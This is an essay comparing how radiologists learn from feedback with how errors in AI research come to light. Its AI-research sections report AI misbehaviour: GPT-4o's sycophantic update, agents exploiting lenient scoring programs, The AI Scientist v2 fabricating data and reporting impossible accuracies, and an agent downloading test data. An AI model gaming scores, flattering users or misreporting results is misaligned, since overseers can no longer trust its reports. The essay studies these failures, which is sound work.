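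Even the improvement in PPV depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for case difficulty and earlier performance. Before adjustment, average PPV for cancer rose by 2.2 percentage points in the DVD group and by 2.1 points among the controls. The controls had also received a report on their first test results, so the trial measured what teaching adds to feedback but could not measure the effect of the feedback itself. It tested radiologists only on prepared cases, not in their clinics.

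Studies without control groups have reported better results. Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* covers a literature review in which sensitivity improved in every study that measured it on test cases, and recall rates in real screening improved in 83% of the studies that reported them. In Britain, 317 screening readers took tests before and after an optional set of cases designed to reduce false alarms. They recalled significantly fewer women afterwards, according to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023). But people who take a second test have already practised on the first, and those who choose extra training might have improved without it.

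*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 25 radiologists in Vietnam. They read 60 mammograms chosen to teach star-shaped tumours, which Vietnamese radiologists often missed, and then saw which cases they had got wrong. On a second set, their sensitivity was about a ninth higher, but their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was nearly a fifth lower. A combined measure of how well they separated women with cancer from women without it was 5% lower. They had become better at locating tumours but also readier to call any mammogram suspicious, so the rise in sensitivity alone makes the improvement look larger than it was. The second set was also harder and contained a different mix of cancers, which makes the two results difficult to compare.

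The least experienced readers seem to have gained the most. Those with less than two years of mammography experience went from finding 38% of the star-shaped tumours to 53%, while the others went from 65% to 69%. A 1992 American study described by Carney and colleagues fits this pattern. Twelve radiologists increased their cancer detection rate by 40% after a course of three to four days, but for most of them it was their first course in breast imaging.

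### Calibration on knee scans

None of these trials measured radiologists' confidence. In a separate experiment, researchers showed 60 radiologists and trainees 30 MRI images of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Half the ligaments were torn. For each image, the participants estimated the probability of a tear, from 0% to 100%. They had left medical school between 1 and 36 years earlier, and those with more experience were better calibrated.

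Twelve trainees took the test at the beginning and end of a two-to-four-week training period in musculoskeletal radiology. In between, they reviewed the signs of a torn ligament. Their calibration improved significantly without years of results from their own patients. But twelve trainees without a control group are weak evidence, and familiarity with the test may explain part of the gain. Good calibration on a test in which half the ligaments are torn may also not carry over to a clinic where far fewer are. Trainees would have to adjust for the lower rate, and they did not practice this on the test.

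Radiologists don't seem to judge their overall ability accurately. In the trial by Geller and colleagues, 50 of 101 participants rated themselves above average or expert at perceiving and weighing findings on mammograms, and only two rated themselves below average.

### How much practising radiologists differ

If ordinary practice provided enough feedback to correct bad habits, experienced radiologists doing the same work should end up with similar skill. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) tests whether they do, using chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Its main analysis covers 4.66 million cases and 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015.

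Some radiologists see sicker patients than others, so a simple comparison of their results would be misleading. In these hospitals, however, whichever radiologist is on call usually reads the next X-ray, so the choice of radiologist is close to random among patients who arrive at the same hospital at similar times. The researchers confirmed that patients' characteristics did little to predict who read their X-rays. With enough cases, differences in results should come mostly from the radiologists.

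The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray. They could not identify false alarms in the same way, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had pneumonia. In breast screening, by contrast, misses are harder to count than false alarms.

A radiologist at the 10th percentile missed pneumonia in 0.2% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile missed it in 1.8%. Diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% at the 10th percentile to 12.3% at the 90th.

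Caution alone can't explain those differences. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists see similar patients, and one diagnoses pneumonia in 90 of every 1,000 while the other, who is more cautious, diagnoses it in 120. The extra 30 diagnoses may catch some cases that the first radiologist missed, but they can't create new misses, so the cautious radiologist should miss the same number or fewer. Chan and colleagues instead found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, so the radiologists must have differed in how well they could tell who was ill.

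The researchers then built a statistical model to separate skill from caution. In the model, skill accounts for 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in patients' outcomes. The model also suggests why less skilled radiologists diagnose more. On average, radiologists behave as if a missed pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, so someone who can't read the image clearly does better to diagnose pneumonia in doubtful cases. Making everyone diagnose at the same rate could therefore harm patients. The Dutch recommendations carry a similar risk. A group that recalls many women may be compensating for weaker reading, and lowering its recall rate would remove that compensation without improving the reading.

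The count of misses is imperfect. Some patients developed pneumonia only after the X-ray, others may have gone to a hospital outside the system, and the emergency doctor shares responsibility for the diagnosis. The model accounts for pneumonia that developed later, and near-random assignment should spread most of the other problems fairly evenly among radiologists. These problems seem unlikely to explain a ninefold difference in miss rates.

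Older radiologists and those who read more chest X-rays were more skilled. More skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones. Practice and effort may improve skill, but the data can't show that they do, because less able radiologists may leave the work or read fewer chest X-rays. It is also unclear whether the radiologists learned from their misses. A patient who came back with pneumonia would have a new X-ray read by whoever was on call that day, and the first radiologist might never hear about the miss.

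### Weighing a prediction from AI

Radiologists now also have to judge how far to trust software, and long experience with images may not prepare them for that. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, they compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

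Seeing the clinical history improved radiologists' assessments, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve them on average. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray.

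A simple case shows the second error. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and a radiologist and an AI each put the chance at 80% for a particular patient. If they had used separate evidence, their odds of 4 to 1 would multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both had relied only on the same shadow, the chance would still be 80%. A radiologist who moves towards 94% has counted the shadow twice. According to the researchers' analysis, giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of its value, but ignoring the overlap can make an assessment worse than it would be without the AI.

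Experience did not reliably protect radiologists from such mistakes. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* found that years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which of the 140 radiologists studied would benefit from AI help. Neither study gave radiologists repeated feedback on when the AI was right, so they might still learn to use it well with such feedback.

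### Outcome feedback, training, repetition and selection

No study has measured how much of radiologists' competence comes from each source, and national programmes make this difficult. Britain's screening programme, for example, gives every radiologist performance reviews, meetings with colleagues and work in diagnostic clinics, so there is no comparison group of radiologists without these.

Learning the results of their own cases probably accounts for a fairly small part of the change in radiologists' performance. Audit statistics had no detectable benefit in the trial by Carney and colleagues, and the Dutch changes have several other possible explanations. American data also offer little sign that radiologists do best where they get the most feedback. They hear about false alarms far more often than about missed cancers, yet AuntMinnie's *Low-performing mammographers need additional training*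 reported in 2010 that 34% to 49% of them fell short of an expert panel's standards on measures related to false alarms, compared with 18% to 28% on sensitivity and cancer detection. This comparison is only suggestive, because the panel may have set stricter standards for false alarms, and fear of lawsuits gives radiologists a reason to tolerate false alarms.

There is better evidence that training helps, especially for beginners, but the evidence that it improves the work of experienced radiologists is weak. The effects of repetition and selection are harder to separate, because the people who read the most scans may have been good at it to begin with. Together, these factors could explain much of experienced radiologists' advantage, but they have not brought everyone to the same standard.

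Training itself depends on outcome feedback, however. In Geller and colleagues' course, biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the women classed as healthy were still free of cancer two years later. This ground truth had accumulated slowly from other radiologists' patients, but a learner using the DVD received it within seconds. Reviewers of agent-run research may therefore be held back more by the lack of a comparable collection of experiments with known faults than by rarely learning how the work they approved turned out.

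## How errors in AI research come to light, and how long it takes

To build a collection of experiments with known faults, someone first has to find the faults. In AI research this happens in three ways, all slow. Another team may replicate the result, testing the same claim with new code, data or conditions. Someone may build on the result and get less from it than they expected. Or a product or a large training run that depends on it may go wrong. None of this happens on a schedule, whereas a woman whose cancer the radiologists missed has another mammogram two or three years later.

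### Replication

Researchers mostly choose to replicate claims that are famous, surprising or important to their own work. Errors in such claims can come to light quickly. In July 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to *Privacy for Free*, which claimed that training a model on a condensed, artificial version of a dataset helps protect the people in the original. By September, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr had replied with *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, arguing that flaws in the experiments and the theory left no statistically significant evidence for the claim. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists this dispute among several cases of reputable researchers publicly contesting top papers, and argues that the conferences have no robust process for correcting such errors.

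Most claims never get this attention. The ML Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event for replications that is now an official track of the NeurIPS conference, accepted 16 papers this year (*MLRC 2026*, 2026). Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* reports that ICML alone accepted 6,352 papers in 2026. If each of the 16 retested four papers, the total would equal about 1% of ICML's output. Outsiders can't replicate unpublished results, and much of what agents produce inside companies is unpublished.

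Replication can also take years when a fair test is expensive. This happened with optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser, and researchers have repeatedly reported alternatives that train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In September 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues published *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which compared ten optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters after carefully tuning each one's settings. Many of the speed-ups were smaller than first reported. The best optimisers trained the smallest models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, and the largest only 1.1 times as fast.

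Much of the original advantage came from comparing new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Researchers had often copied AdamW's settings from earlier work, and for a model of 100 million parameters, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone could make training up to twice as fast. Three of the four people who did the retesting had also helped to develop Sophia, an optimiser announced in May 2023 with a claimed twofold speed-up, so in this case the finding did reach people who had made such a claim, 28 months later.

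In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues challenged the retest in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They argued that the advantage shrinks only if researchers adjust the settings wrongly as models grow. With their rules for adjusting the settings, the optimiser Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Someone who had approved an optimiser because of a twofold speed-up could conclude from either paper that the number was probably too high, but whether the optimiser was still worth using on a large model remained in dispute.

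### Downstream use and the scaling laws

Researchers constantly build on each other's work, so downstream use tests many more claims than formal replication does. Even so, one of the most influential errors in recent AI research survived more than two years of heavy use.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which examined how best to use a fixed computing budget to train a language model. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. On the same budget, doubling the model's size therefore halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Kaplan and colleagues trained many fairly small models, fitted curves to the results, and concluded that the best N grows as the computing budget to the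 power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the budget should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Over the next two years, developers built very large models without increasing the amount of training text to match. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, published in December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

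In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, overturned the earlier advice. The team trained more than 400 models and found that the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of the computing budget, so ten times the computing power calls for about 3.2 times as much of both. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing power as Gopher had needed. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, although it was a quarter of the size.

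The old advice had lasted 26 months, and finding out why it was wrong took another two years. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and the 2020 study had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths. In June 2024, two papers gave other explanations. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the difference to how the 2020 study counted parameters. It had left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. Leaving them out makes models seem to grow faster than they do, which raises the exponent.

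Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its causes one at a time. They corrected how the study counted the computation in the model's last layer, shortened an overly long warm-up at the start of training, and tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. The result then agreed closely with the 2022 advice. Carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential, so the paper that corrected the error was probably wrong about what mainly caused it.

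The 2022 paper also contained an error of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best allocation in three ways, and the third was to fit a formula for the model's loss (its average error in predicting text):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

With a fixed budget, the loss in this formula is lowest when N grows as the budget to the power β/(α + β). The published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give an exponent of 0.45, below the 0.50 and 0.49 from the other two methods. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula (*Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*). They got α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which give an exponent of 0.51. They also noticed that the published margins of error were implausibly narrow and would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500.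 The 2022 team then found that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit.

The 2022 paper was one of the most widely read in the field, and anyone who read it closely could have seen that its third method disagreed with the other two. Even so, 25 months passed before anyone published the explanation.

Later work has mostly supported the 2022 advice, though developers often have good reason not to follow it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this hardly changed the conclusions. The advice was about getting the best model from a given training budget. By then, many developers were also counting the cost of running the model, which favours small models trained for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of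 Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

Two years of downstream use did not expose the 2020 error because developers who followed the advice got better models than they had before, so nothing appeared to have failed. To see the loss, someone had to train a smaller model on more text with the same budget, which was very expensive at full scale. People who use a result notice a mistake much more readily when it breaks something than when it makes something worse than it could have been.

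Even when a failure is clear, it may not be clear which result caused it. If a team combines ten earlier findings and gets a poor model, the error could be in any of the findings or in the team's own code. The team may just go back to the previous version, and the reviewer who approved the bad finding will then not learn that it was wrong.

### Later failure

Errors can come to light much faster when a model fails in public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The update combined several changes that had each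 looked beneficial on its own but may have caused the problem together.

The people who approved this release learned of their mistake within three days, sooner than a radiologist usually gets a biopsy result, because they had a huge number of users and anyone could see the fault in an ordinary conversation. They knew the update as a whole was bad, but it was less clear which of the experiments behind it had given misleading results, or whether each result was accurate for its own change but did not hold once the changes were combined.

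Rare faults take longer to appear. A safeguard against something that would otherwise happen in one conversation in a million can seem to work for a long time even if it doesn't. If nobody puts a result into a product, product use can't reveal its errors.

### What delay does to the visible error rate

An example with invented numbers shows how badly slow feedback can mislead. Suppose a company approves 200 agent-run results at once and 30 of them are wrong, a true error rate of 15%. Errors come to light with a median delay of 24 months, and at a steady rate, so that every two years half of those still hidden surface. After t months, the expected number of known errors is

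30 × (1 − 2^(−t/24))

| Months since approval | Known errors | Visible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.25% |
| 12 | 8.8 | 4.4% |
| 24 | 15 | 7.5% |
| 48 | 22.5 | 11.25% |

After three months, the company's records make its reviewers look twelve times as reliable as they are. The records can also make an overconfident reviewer look better than a well-calibrated one. Suppose one reviewer gave 85% confidence to every result, which is perfectly calibrated, and another gave 99%. If the company counts every result without a known error as correct, their Brier scores after three months are 0.031 and 0.012, where lower is better. Once all the errors are known, the scores are 0.128 and 0.147, so the first reviewer did better.

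A company that knew the typical delay could correct for it. About 8.3% of errors should surface within three months, so 2.5 known errors imply about 30 in total. But the estimate is very unstable with such small counts. One known error would imply 12 in total, and four would imply 48. The company also wouldn't know the typical delay for a new kind of research. If only 10 of the 200 results were wrong and the median delay were seven months, it would see about the same 2.5 errors after three months, and it would have to wait longer to tell the two situations apart.

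Growth in the number of approvals makes this worse, because most approved results are then recent. If approvals doubled every six months, with the same delay and error rate, only a fifth of the errors made so far would be known at any time. The visible rate would stay near 3% while the growth continued, and errors that nobody ever finds would lower it further.

### Agents as replicators

Agents could do the replicating too. If an agent can test a claim in a day, the 24-month median in the example is out of date, because it reflects a time when replication took a person months of work with little reward. Two exercises in the summer of 2026 tested this on papers from that year's ICML. Both mixed replication with reruns, in which someone executes the original code on the original data.

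SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, audited all 168 papers that ICML selected for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. Its system downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's claims. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the audit, SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same 34 and eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, so fewer than one paper in ten exceeded 80% by either report's count.

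Some of the faults were serious. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another included a table of scores from a judging model, but the released code contained no such model.

The second exercise was larger and more open. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and alphaXiv, a platform for research papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to test ICML papers between 15 July and 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*. Participants published a logbook for each paper, with the experiments and results for each claim, and an automated judge assigned the verdicts. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a small-scale "toy" reproduction earned one, and anything else earned none. Participants therefore had no reason to prefer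 confirming a claim to refuting it, which is unusual in science, but they did have a reason to avoid an inconclusive verdict.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers, or about 35% of those ICML had accepted. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, falsified or contested at least one in 23%, and reproduced 266 papers in full. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem and a program that optimised a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. When the organisers contacted authors, several confirmed the findings and began corrections.

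No earlier replication effort in the field had come close to this coverage and speed. Scott also quotes a peer reviewer of one highly rated paper who gave a low confidence score because they had not checked all the proofs carefully. Agents later found an error in one of those proofs, so the reviewer's low confidence was a better guide to the paper's correctness than the conference's decision to accept it.

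Agents save labour, but they don't reduce the computing power an experiment needs. SAI estimated that the median cost of completely rerunning an oral paper would be about $8,900 at Google's list prices. For 17 of the 105 papers the cost would exceed $100,000, and for the most expensive it would be nearly $2.2 million. A company can afford to replicate its cheap agent-run experiments routinely, but a large training run costs roughly as much to repeat as it did the first time.

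Replicators also need the original materials. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to examine 100 randomly chosen papers. Code was available for 87, but the agent found the code behind every traced result for only eight papers. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among published research agents. Of 24 working systems they reviewed, 83% came with code but only 38% with the traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. Companies' internal research could be easier to check in this respect than published papers, because a company can require its agents to keep everything.

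Agents' success at replication seems to depend heavily on the test. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent worked through four papers three times each and matched all 158 results it set out to reproduce. But 黄 (2026) reports in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that ten models all did badly on PaperBenchX, a newer replication test.

### Why a failed reproduction is weak evidence of error

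Many of SAI's failures to reproduce claims had little to do with whether the claims were true. Files were missing, software had changed since the authors used it, and four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median share of claims it reproduced rose from 28–30% to 42–50%. In economics, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, checked 4,452 sets of published data and code and found mismatches in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Even a real difference in numbers may not affect a paper's conclusion, so these mismatches don't establish that 78% of the articles are wrong.

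A failed attempt to reproduce a claim may be only weak evidence that the claim is wrong, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 15% of claims are wrong, and that attempts to reproduce them fail 90% of the time for wrong claims and 40% of the time for sound ones. Of 1,000 claims, 135 wrong ones and 340 sound ones would fail, so only 28% of the failures would be real errors. A success would be more informative, since only 15 of the 525 claims that passed would be wrong. A company could therefore use cheap reproduction attempts to clear many results and save its people's time for the rest, but it would badly misjudge its reviewers if it counted every failure as their mistake.

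The Hugging Face challenge shows that verdicts can be wrong. Abid reports that some claimed falsifications did not survive review, and that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the participant who came second, counted the public records again and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical claim about a quantity that could take values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations found that the claim failed at exactly 2/3. Another participant tested mostly values from 0.1 to 0.5, where the claim held, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own verdict. In radiology terms, this feedback had good coverage and a short delay, but its accuracy was doubtful.

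### Claims that cheap attempts cannot reach

Hugging Face's guide for participants' agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allowed a small toy version of an experiment when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, as long as the agent labelled it clearly. Some toy versions barely tested the original claim. One paper had claimed that a system for recommending AI agents would also work on a marketplace it had not seen in training. Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested this by giving a language model five mathematics problems. The model solved four, and the logbook called this "directionally consistent" with the claim, although the test involved no recommendations.

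The guide also let agents replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still report a full reproduction, as long as the paper wasn't about the commercial model itself. This is reasonable for a claim about a general method, but it doesn't test whether the result held for the original model, and nobody can check that if the provider has withdrawn it.

Checking other claims takes longer runs or larger models than a small attempt allows. Abid mentions counterexamples that shorter runs had missed because they appeared only late in an experiment. In the optimiser study, a test at 0.1 billion parameters would have confirmed a speed-up that had mostly disappeared at 1.2 billion. The 2020 scaling advice is the clearest case. Porian and colleagues reproduced its result when they repeated its choices, so an agent that faithfully repeated the original small experiments might well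 have confirmed it.

Claims about future models cannot be checked in advance, however much is spent. A researcher may find that a training method keeps today's models honest and conclude that it will work on much more capable ones. Even if agents replicated the finding on every model now available, the reviewer who approved the conclusion would not learn whether it was right until the next model could be tested.

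## Fast checks on agent-run experiments and what they miss

A reviewer can check many other claims in AI research within hours, well before a radiologist would get a biopsy result. A computer can check each step of a formal proof. If an agent claims that its model classifies images better than an older one, the reviewer can test both on images that weren't used to train either one. If the agent reports a number from an experiment, someone can rerun the code and check whether it gives the same number.

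Reviewers can also choose which results to check, including ones that look sound, which screening programmes can't do for women whose mammograms looked normal. For claims of this kind, reviewers could get feedback on more of their judgements than radiologists do, and get it sooner.

In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) spent six days in October and about $180 on model usage applying an AI research agent to 14 problems whose answers a program or existing data could check. The agent improved on the best published results for four catalogued open problems in quantum information. For one of them, it found a circuit that prepares a particular quantum state with 44 gates in six layers, while the best published 44-gate circuit had eight. Anyone can simulate the new circuit and count its gates, so a person who wrongly approved it could find out the same day.

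### Computer-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts containing an internal model's claimed solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

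A delay of one day is far shorter than any in breast screening. The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the share that is wrong may be higher, because many of the errors in a new batch may still be hidden. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. One error can also invalidate several results. The release included a solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. That solution depends on two other new results from the release.

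None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with a computer-checked proof. About 45% of the 722 came with some code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that a computer generally checks them. This check would catch a sign error that breaks the argument.

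Machine-checked proofs can greatly reduce a reviewer's work. By August 2026, OpenAI had published ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof. The computer can check the arguments, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that people must still read the formal statement of each theorem and decide whether it addresses the question that matters.

That translation step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a theorem says that every object with properties A and B also has property C, but a slip in the formal definition of B means that no object can have both A and B. Lean will accept a proof, because a statement about no objects is trivially true, but the proof doesn't address the original problem. The risk may be greater when the same model does the translating and the proving. AxiomProver, described in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed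 journals* (2026), works this way. It translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof, in some cases within about 24 hours, while a separate checker verifies every step. If the model mistranslates the problem, the checker can only confirm that the proof is valid for the mistranslated version.

How much work this leaves depends on the theorem. One of OpenAI's October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, and Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the standard Lean definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. Other code in the release doesn't state the main theorem. This is true of about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, or 13%, according to a passage from Xena's post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). For example, one manuscript has a proof of Lech's conjecture,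 an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a computer has checked a paper's main result just because the paper came with Lean code.

Radiologists face a similar problem, an accurate check of the wrong thing, when a biopsy needle misses the tumour and the pathologist correctly reports benign tissue.

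Any program that scores answers has this weakness. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of work. In three later runs, an agent also chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, and Ganesan replaced the human check on that program with three automatic ones. The system ran the program on cases with known answers, had a second agent try to fool it, and had a third agent check the final result without seeing the program. In one of the three runs, the score pointed in the wrong direction and none of these checks detected the error.

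### Four defects behind a good score

Most claims in AI research are about how well something works, which can't be proved mathematically, so researchers usually test them on held-out data. The model learns from a training set, the researchers compare versions of it on a validation set, and at the end they score the chosen version on a test set. Because the model has never seen the test examples, its score should be a fair estimate of how it will do on new ones, and for a small model the test takes minutes.

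But a score is only as reliable as the procedure that produced it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out the whole research process, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four defects that can make a score misleading. They invented a puzzle so that no model could have been trained on it. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might, for instance, accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The systems had to develop a model that learns to tell accepted rows from rejected ones.

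Data leakage is the use of information from the test set before the final test. Suppose a model gets 70% of new examples right, but a fifth of the test examples were also in its training data and it has memorised them. Its test score will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, and the extra six points will disappear when someone uses the model on new data.

To catch leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with the flipped labels, so without leakage its accuracy could not be much above 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data it had been given or made up data, and the finished papers sometimes left this out. In four of those five runs, it reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. The researchers knew such scores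 were impossible, but an ordinary reader would have seen an excellent result.

Selective reporting can inflate a score even if every test is run correctly. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that are all 70% accurate and tests each on 1,000 examples. Each score will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points by chance. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. An agent that reports only this method will seem to have found an improvement of nearly three points, even though none of the methods is better than the others.

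Both systems selected in this way. Each has an internal scoring step that determines which of its experiments to take further. Luo and colleagues gave this step sets of five experiments ranked from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores, as it should, would have made the same choices. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top experiment 82% of the time and never the bottom one. Afterward, it picked the top one 31.5% of the time and the bottom one 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the top experiment and from 1% to 10% for the bottom.

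The third problem is the choice of metric, because the same predictions can score well on one metric and badly on another. If only 1% of examples are positive, a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable metrics for their puzzle, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then added errors to the test labels that lowered one metric more than the other. The systems chose metrics arbitrarily rather than favouring the one with the better score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, but reported both in 17 of 20 runs when the colour metric came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 40% of its runs and used others it had chosen.

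The fourth defect is a convenient choice of benchmark, a standard set of examples on which researchers compare methods. Each system had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, which ranged from easy to extremely hard and had meaningless names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly among difficulty levels until the list also showed the best previous score on each dataset. The easiest group then rose from 18% of its choices to 47%. A method that does well on the easiest datasets may do badly on harder ones, and a reader who sees only the four chosen can't tell.

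Rerunning the code would not reveal any of these four defects. If the code leaks test data into training, a rerun will leak the same data and give the same inflated score. The finished paper is not much help either. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for each defect in 200 projects, half of which had it. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With the trace and the code as well, it was right 74% of the time, and its sensitivity rose from 47% to 78%.

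Even at the better figure, people would have a lot of work left, because the model also raised a false alarm on 30% of the projects without the defect. If one project in ten had a given defect, the model would correctly flag 78 of 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. The model and both research systems are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. They are less likely to remove the need for the trace, because even a very capable reader can't find the 19 failed methods in a paper that doesn't mention them.

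### An agent that downloaded the test data

A more recent case shows leakage in a real project and how a good trace can help. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had an agent develop a model that predicts how mutations change a protein's function. They tested the model on ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory measurements, and told the agent to avoid the test data.

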